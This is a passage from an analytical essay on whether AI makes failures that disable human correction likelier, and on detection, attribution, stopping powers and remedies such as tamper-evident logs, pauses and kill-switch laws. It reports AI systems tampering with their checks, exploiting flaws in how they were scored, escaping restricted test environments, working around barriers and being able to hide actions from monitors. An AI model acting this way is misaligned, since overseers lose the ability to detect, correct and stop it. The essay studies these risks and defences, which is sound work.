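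The regime could also store an exact copy of an AI that understood its founding principles, and consult fresh copies whenever later systems seemed to drift from them. Digital error correction would protect those principles, including any mistakes in them, from accidental change.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up, or that one institution already dominates. They also assume that people learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do. They think AI might take control instead if people keep building more powerful AI without ever learning to do this.

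Ending ageing would remove one cause of change, but that may not make much difference. The paper mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, which found that it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Leaders can also lose power while still alive, as Khrushchev did when the Central Committee removed him and Lysenko lost his last patron. The economist Bryan Caplan, however, thought succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, so a dictator's death may matter more to policy than to the survival of the regime.

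### Lock-in escape velocity

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events this century could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He thinks a regime could lock in its power without a perfect plan at the start. Its leaders might secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

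Longer and longer terms do not by themselves give a regime a good chance of lasting indefinitely. The risk of its falling in each term must also shrink. Suppose the first term lasts ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero as more terms pass. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent. The leaders therefore have to keep getting better at preventing their own downfall, faster than new threats appear.

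People who claimed to have founded a permanent order have usually been wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that past instability does not prove future instability, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. This is logically sound, but it doesn't show that lasting stability is near.

Experts can't reliably forecast which things will last. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Forecasts over millions of years are much further from anything researchers can test, although that uncertainty also makes lock-in hard to rule out.

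Some stability would help people correct mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every change except those that come through a few approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution that protects free elections is an existing attempt to do this. But whoever writes the list of approved routes may leave out one that people later need.

### AI as an aid to correction

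AI can read far more than any team of investigators. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI research, such as errors in formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. This rate does not measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

Official archives also contain errors and injustices. Since 2021 California has required counties to find and strike out old clauses in property deeds that barred people from homes because of their race. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani et al., 2024) describes a language model trained to search millions of deed records in Santa Clara County. The model found about 7,500 of these clauses and saved an estimated 86,500 hours of reading.

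AI can also help correct failures. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, competing AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Faster repairs would have helped after the Morris worm, when some manufacturers were slow to supply fixes. But attackers can use similar systems to find flaws, so defenders gain only if they install the repairs first.

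AI may help people complain more effectively. In *Enhancing Human Persuasion With Large Language Models* (2023), Shin, Kim and Shin studied complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. Complaints probably written with AI were more likely to bring the customer some relief. This could be because people who use AI differ from other complainants, but in the researchers' experiment, readers also responded more favourably to complaints that ChatGPT had edited. The advantage may shrink once everyone uses AI, especially if offices receive more complaints than they can read and use AI to reject them.

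The Robodebt case shows where such tools could help. Staff could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year to find the 60 or so that rejected averaging. Suppose an AI picked out 95 per cent of those 60 and wrongly picked out 2 per cent of the rest. Staff would have had about 316 decisions to read, including 57 that rejected averaging. But the department kept averaging even after rulings it knew about, such as Carney's.

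## Does AI make correction-disabling failures likelier than merely severe ones?

AI probably makes correction-disabling failures more frequent, because nobody can recall a model that many people have copied and because some AI systems have already tampered with the checks on them. It is much less clear that they will become a larger share of serious failures, since AI will also cause many serious failures that can be corrected. Nobody has the data to measure either trend, and experts disagree widely about the most extreme cases.

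### Frequency, share and the chance for a given failure

"Likelier" could mean that disabling failures happen more often, that they make up a larger share of serious failures, or that any given failure is more likely to disable correction. Suppose a decade without AI brings 10 merely severe failures and 1 disabling one, while a decade with AI brings 40 and 2. The number of disabling failures doubles, but their share falls from 9 per cent (1 in 11) to 5 per cent (2 in 42).

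The share can also rise while the world gets safer. If AI helped engineers prevent 8 of the original 10 severe failures but did not prevent the one disabling failure, the share would rise from 9 to 33 per cent.

Frequency and share affect incident learning differently. In the decade without AI, people get an average of 10 lessons before the first disabling failure and have about ten years to apply them. With AI, they get 20 lessons but only about five years. This helps if people have too few incidents to learn from, but hurts if each investigation takes years, as the Comet's did.

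The claim about any given failure compares like with like, so it can be true even when the share falls. In this invented example, AI makes failures of both kinds half again as likely to disable correction:

| | Failures | Chance that each disables correction | Disabling failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI:** software its maker hosts | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| **Before AI:** software anyone can copy | 100 | 20% | 20 |
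| **With AI:** software its maker hosts | 900 | 3% | 27 |
| **With AI:** software anyone can copy | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The overall share still falls from 11 to 6 per cent, because most of the new failures happen in hosted software, where correction is easier. Something similar could easily happen with AI, because many of its everyday failures, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, do harm without disabling the capacity to correct them.

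### Which properties of AI favour disabling failures?

Speed mostly makes failures more severe. A system that works ten times as fast can do ten times the damage before anyone reacts, but people can often still correct the failure afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the crash, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Speed disables correction only if the damage reaches the means of correction before people can respond, as nearly happened to Maersk's backups in the NotPetya attack.

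When many people use one model, a single flaw can affect all of them, which makes severe failures more likely. But with so many users, someone is also more likely to notice the flaw, and a company that hosts the model can repair it for everyone. Correction is more at risk when people use the same model to do the work and to check it. Suppose an AI gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and an independent checker catches 90 per cent of the errors, leaving 0.5 per cent of cases wrong. If the checker is prone to the same mistakes as the AI and catches only 45 per cent of the errors, 2.75 per cent of cases stay wrong, although the AI makes no more errors than before.

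Opacity makes both kinds of failure more likely, because testers miss faults before release and investigators struggle to find them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. People found that fault, but the causes of harm are harder to identify with social media. Researchers still dispute whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms critics blame on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to present the same difficulty.

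Copying a model more clearly makes disabling failures especially likely, because it removes the means of correction. It also makes severe failures likelier, because it lets more people misuse the model. But this depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights or only hosts the model.

Dependence also contributes to both kinds of failure, since it makes a breakdown more harmful and makes managers reluctant to use the off switch. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions does not in itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to overrule the system and a practical way to replace it.

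Systems that act against correction are the clearest case, because they directly target detection, authority or remedy. This behaviour can also make a failure more severe by prolonging it. How much weight the case deserves depends on how often such behaviour occurs outside artificial tests.

### How good is the evidence from tests?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They asked whether each test measured what it was meant to, covered the whole property, and produced results that would carry over to real use.

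They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The evidence leaned against models understanding their own situation, and the two studies of self-replication had opposing results. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

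Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which biased their review toward alarming results, since these attract more attention than null ones. That makes it more striking that they still found the evidence weak. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that the most realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be too dangerous to run, so strong evidence may never be available in advance. The breaches of July 2026 involved newer models and real targets, which makes up for some of the missing realism, although the testers had switched off safeguards.

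### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control. They expect its effects on society to be very large but to take decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but companies must then turn them into products, and people must change how they work. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

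People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think this caution gives people time to find faults while the stakes are low. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would never be given a more important job.

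Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there are options between approving an AI's every action and trusting it completely. Operators can audit a system before use, monitor it while it runs, limit its access, and make its actions reversible. Companies have a commercial reason to do this, because a badly controlled product is too unreliable to sell. Among makers of self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may deceive its testers, but consider this an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve.

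They doubt that anyone can forecast the worst outcomes, so they recommend resilience, as Wildavsky did. They oppose nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because those organisations would become single points of failure. They concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared.

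Narayanan and Kapoor defended this policy in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their economic argument but thought that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government powers. They replied that their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. It had never relied on slow adoption, since an attacker does not need to reorganise a company. For years, freely available software has found security flaws far faster than any person could, and defenders have used it to repair their own systems. They argue that restrictions would gain only months, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

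But Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They describe the US government as bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. This weakens their argument, because resilience is largely the capacity to correct, and it depends on institutions they say are performing badly.

"AI as Normal Technology" also lists concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy among AI's likely harms. It describes these as unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but all of them would make other failures harder to correct. So even if AI is a normal technology, it could make correction-disabling failures more frequent.

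### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself rapidly within about ten years, answered the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most careful users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. This is good evidence that AI spreads quickly, but not that people have given up control, because doctors who consult a chatbot still sign the prescriptions themselves.

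The reply is more persuasive about the AI companies themselves, because they can use a new model the day they finish it. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI still shut the model down with the ordinary methods they recommend.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures such as monitoring and limited access are valuable while AI is about as capable as people. It doubts that they will work on much more capable systems, and compares them to ordinary email security, which protects people from fraudsters but not from a determined spy agency. Defensive AI may not help either, if the defenders' systems have the same dangerous aims as the attackers'. The group therefore thinks people need AI with safe aims as well as safeguards around it, and fears people will get only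 one chance to achieve this, the critical try that Yudkowsky also describes.

The two sides also disagree about "speculative" risks. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for risks that may turn out to be zero once researchers know more. An example is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements all but ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, which depends on events nobody can measure in advance. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative.

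The distinction is useful, but it does not justify ignoring the risk. Waiting before taking an irreversible step is worth more when research may soon show whether a danger is real, as in the forest road example. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing the uncertainty, but they are less willing to restrict AI in the meantime.

### Why each step needs its own evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki object to arguments that jump from a dangerous AI to the end of humanity. An AI system must first have serious effects, and these must spread widely. Attempts to stop them must then fail, a catastrophe must follow, and survivors must be unable to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is about 3 per cent. If the first step were certain, the chance would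 still be only about 6 per cent.

People can also lose control without a catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki add up two separate probabilities:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *E* is a permanent existential outcome, *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. They give no estimates. As an illustration, suppose *P*(*C*) is 10 per cent, *Q* is 95 per cent, and the chance of gradually losing control without a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The total risk of *E* is then 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 per cent, and two-thirds of it comes from futures without a catastrophe.

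The demand for evidence is fair, but it applies most strongly to claims about extinction. Most failures that disable correction would take far fewer steps than extinction would. The Post Office blocked correction for years without any damage to civilisation, so doubts about extinction are not a good reason to doubt that AI could disable correction in a company or a ministry.

### Expert estimates of loss of control

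Estimates depend heavily on how people define loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term when AI operates outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes cases where people give it up passively. Uuk and colleagues require only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. The attack on Hugging Face arguably meets this last definition but not the other two, because people ended it within days.

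Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues that comes closest to separating severe failures from disabling ones. It rates loss of control by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The scheme has no name for a failure that does little harm but persists, like the loss of Viking 1.

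The International AI Safety Report gives no single probability for loss of control. According to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, the report found that some experts consider it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that for it to happen, systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down.

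Survey estimates depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent. They asked others about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19 per cent. The second question describes a narrower event, which cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so these answers are rough impressions. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

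The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament comes closer to comparing severe failures with disabling ones. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, estimated the chances by 2100 of a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and of extinction. The last column is the median estimate for extinction divided by the median for catastrophe.

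| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, specialists | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The two groups' estimates for AI differed by a factor of six to eight, but both groups gave figures implying that an AI catastrophe was much likelier than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. That supports the claim that a given failure is likelier to be terminal if AI causes it. The support is limited because the forecasts predate ChatGPT, dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide to what any forecaster believed, and extinction is only the most extreme way to lose the means of correction.

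### What incident databases leave out

Counting incidents may not be a better method than asking experts, because a database contains only failures that someone detected, recognised as failures and reported. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the public AI Incident Database draws on news reports and so reflects journalists' choices about what to cover. In 2005, newspapers were reporting Horizon's victims as thieves, so a similar database of software failures would probably have had no entry for Horizon.

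This matters mainly because disabling failures are probably missed more often than merely severe ones, since many of them work by damaging people's ability to detect or attribute failures. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of lost control, people may be unable to detect the incident, attribute it or recover from it.

Suppose 40 severe and 10 disabling failures happen in a year, and a database records 90 per cent of the severe ones but only 10 per cent of the disabling ones. It will show 36 and 1, so disabling failures will appear to be 3 per cent of the total rather than 20 per cent. If they then double to 20 but become half as likely to be recorded, the database will still show 1. The count can also rise without any new failure, because a search of old records, like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach, adds past incidents to the database.

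A long record of recoverable failures can overstate how reliably failures can be corrected, because those that disable correction may go unrecorded. If a complete database listed 1,000 independent failures and none had disabled correction, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such failures disable correction. If the database would have included only a tenth of the disabling failures, the limit would rise to about 3 per cent. A failure that left nobody able to keep records would not appear in any database.

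## What keeps the means of correction in working order?

Most measures that protect the capacity to correct let someone other than the operator check the records, see the evidence or order a stop. The best evidence that such measures work comes from older industries, because those written for AI are too new to have much of a track record. By December 2026, AI companies had paused their own work several times, but few laws let anyone else force them to pause.

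### Detection: records and protected reporting

Outsiders can detect whether an operator has rewritten a log without holding a full copy, which might be bulky or private. They can use a hash, a short code calculated from a text that almost certainly changes if the text does. Suppose each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the operator sends the newest hash to an outsider every night. If anyone then alters an old entry, the final hash will not match the outsider's.

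The method requires few resources, but it would have preserved Horizon's false record of a £32,000 delivery that was really £8,000. It also cannot help when the system never records an action. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported that agents inside OpenAI could have used one flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

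People inside a company often know about a failure first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, notes that California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models to punish safety staff who tell the authorities or a superior about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and report on it to their directors every quarter. The protection covers only specific and substantial dangers, and the OpenAI staff who saw odd traffic in May 2026 might not have known that it posed a danger of that kind.

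These rules are too new to have a track record. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered from fraud against the government, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. This supports rewarding people who report more than it supports merely forbidding retaliation. Rewards also attract mistaken and opportunistic claims, which somebody has to investigate.

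Companies must report some of their own failures. California gives developers 15 days to tell a state office about a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. Both states' laws require a report within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But neither state publishes the individual reports, and neither law specifies what the office should do with them.

### Warning levels

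In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for deciding when warning signs call for action. Level 1 covers behaviour that researchers have seen only in tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several uses. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

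Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the report, says in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still, in theory, reverse the situation. This is close to the difference between a severe failure and a correction-disabling one. But the written criteria do not mention reversal, and they can assign a different level than Verma's test would. The attack on Hugging Face had two features of level 4, concealment and a real break-in, yet people stopped it. A model that copied itself somewhere out of reach and did no harm would be level 2 on the written criteria, because it would be an isolated incident, but at least level 4 on Verma's test.

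Verma's test is more useful for deciding how quickly to act but harder to apply during an incident, as JPL found with Viking 1. Nobody has yet shown that either version gives warning in time.

### Attribution: investigators with their own evidence

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to two of the company's models and found emissions far above the legal limit on ordinary roads. After the researchers published their results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted cheating. It later paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and an American court sent an engineer and a manager to prison. The researchers found the excess emissions because they took their own measurements, in conditions the software did not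 recognise as a test.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is access to a company's internal models and raw records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the unedited chains of thought. METR also declared that the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. Readers could therefore tell whether secrecy had affected the findings. However, the companies took part voluntarily, and each outsider with access adds to the risk of a leak.

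The EU AI Act creates a scientific panel that can warn of a dangerous general-purpose model, but only the European Commission can force the developer to open it for inspection. The Act also requires businesses that use a high-risk system to report a serious incident first to its provider and then to the authorities. Perez proposes that businesses report to both at once, and that the authorities be required to give a reasoned decision by a deadline when the evidence is credible. Officials would receive more false alarms, but the provider could no longer explain the problem away before the authorities heard of it.

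A duty to disclose adverse evidence is weak if only the party that owes it knows the evidence exists. The Post Office had such a duty as a prosecutor, and the Australian department had one in the Robodebt appeals, but neither fulfilled it. The duty works better if an investigator can search the files and a court can punish the individuals who hid evidence.

AI may make this harder. Anthropic's safety policy accepts that AI systems could one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might also be good at obscuring evidence. The policy says such assessments should meet very high standards of evidence. Perez rightly finds this inadequate, because a high standard does not help if the system being assessed has corrupted the evidence. METR already faced a mild version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which that model had taken part.

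### Authority: who stops harmful systems

Perez had two AI models from rival companies separately classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it and did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) to do so. The pattern reversed for AI agents and other highly autonomous systems, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

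Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

The split between law and technology is less certain than the low number of stops. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez also, by convention, counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, which raises the number of incidents in that category. A database of harms will miss many systems that somebody stopped before they caused harm.

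A court can issue an injunction to stop harmful conduct, sometimes within hours. But someone who knows about the harm must request the injunction and be able to pay a lawyer, and the order cannot retrieve copies that have already been shared. In one English case, the High Court barred unidentified people from sharing intimate images from a woman's missing phone, but it could not undo earlier sharing. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent, but the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had done so.

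Agencies with emergency powers can act before a court does, and the better emergency orders also set the conditions for resuming operation. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX without setting a return date and required specified repairs to each aircraft before it could fly again. Perez found no AI law that specifies who may allow a halted system to restart or what evidence that decision requires.

Some safety rules make stopping the default. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, drivers, guards and gatekeepers carried small explosive charges to place on the track as a warning. A driver who set one off had to stop, then go on cautiously, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Researchers have proposed AI chips that would similarly shut down unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission. Such chips would stop even if the operator had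 lost control of them, but a fault at the office that issued the permissions could stop all of them at once.

### The pauses of 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a known way to bypass the safeguards but published no specific security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the method.

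OpenAI has twice chosen to pause training. In August it said it had halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

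| Pause | Trigger | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A demonstrated way round the safeguards | US government; Anthropic extended it to all users | 19 days, to 1 July |
| OpenAI's training of models for release | The Hugging Face attack and rapid internal progress | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI's most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October |

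In August, Anthropic also disclosed two earlier steps that it had not made public at the time. In February it had undone some training after finding that a model was exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and in April it had frozen some training environments.

These pauses show that companies can, and sometimes will, stop valuable work. OpenAI behaved better in August and September than in June, when its staff let the hacking test continue after an alert. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. It also kept working on its products, so the pauses do not show what it would do if stopping meant losing its customers. The government's order came from outside the company, but officials had improvised it from export law and published no standard for lifting it.

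### Promises and laws

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI followed. The arrangement would rest on contracts, so its strength depends on who can end them and how easily. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord recommends internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but does not mention halting a system.

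In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two of the three competitive situations the policy describes. That promise does not cover a model that is already running. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

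Laws can bind a company even after it changes its mind, but few provide for stopping an AI system. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contained a binding requirement to stop or be able to stop, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam applied to a system in operation. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the EU AI Act will require such systems to have a stop button or something similar. Businesses will also have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it dangerous, but the Act gives no public authority the power to press the button. The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The California and New York laws on advanced AI require reports but give nobody the power to interrupt a model.

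The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the new power might not have applied to it.

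The bill was still in committee in late November. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take. Trump had said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

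### Remedy: limits, delays and fallbacks

The simplest way to make an AI agent's mistakes correctable is to limit what it can do. An agent without the password to a payment system cannot easily empty an account. Such limits also reduce the useful work it can do. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped trying when they met a barrier, while a newer one often kept looking for a way around it, so the limits may have looked stronger than they were. In OpenAI's September tests, agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, but the company says it found no easy way for them to do this while also hiding from its monitors.

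Developers can release a model in stages, so that faults appear while few people depend on it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies, and released Fable 5, the same model with filters, to everyone. But a small group of careful users may not find the faults that millions of others would.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works well when the maker controls every copy. In 2023 Tesla corrected about two million cars with a software update, without taking them off the road. But rollback does not retrieve messages an agent has sent or payments it has made. Perez therefore proposes requiring a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding transfers or keeping deleted files recoverable.

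How much this helps depends on detection. If people are equally likely to notice an error in any hour and take *m* hours on average, a hold of *T* hours gives them time to catch a share of the errors equal to

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

If problems take an average of 12 hours to detect, a one-day hold catches 86 per cent of them. If the average is 54 days, the time OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, the hold catches about 2 per cent. The hold also delays every legitimate transaction, so it makes sense only for actions that could do serious harm.

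Shutting a system down can itself cause a disaster. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its engine, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply air, the air brakes gradually failed, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI agent is even harder to stop safely, because the model, the program that uses it and the tools it controls may run on different companies' machines. Stopping one can leave the others carrying out instructions already sent.

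Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service that runs without AI, so that they could switch AI off and still assess urgent patients, authorise payments or supply water. No existing law requires this. Staff would have to practise the old methods regularly, which costs money every year and seems wasteful until they need them.

Companies and governments also need to plan who will do what in an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend fixed rules for escalating warnings, regular exercises, and containment measures that people can use quickly. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources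 before anyone notices.

### A power to stop in the wrong hands

A government that can stop dangerous AI can also stop a critic's AI or a rival's. The Soviet state used its authority over science to shut down genetics, which left nobody able to correct Lysenko. The order against Anthropic shows that a democracy can also halt a product used by hundreds of millions of people and not publish its reasons. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

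Even a well-meant suspension can do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the government then issued a similar one. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Perez answers that the law should limit the power. An order should name the activity it stops, give reasons, say what would allow the system to restart, and expire soon unless officials show that it is still needed. The company should be able to get a quick review. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide part of this. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would get a decision within five days, after which it could go to court. The order would stay in force during reconsideration. But the bill sets no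 time limit on the order and no conditions for ending it.

Another answer is to divide the power. Suppose three bodies each miss 10 per cent of real emergencies and each want to stop the system in 5 per cent of false alarms. If they judge independently, the results depend on how many must agree:

| Who must agree | Real emergencies missed | Wrongful stops in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
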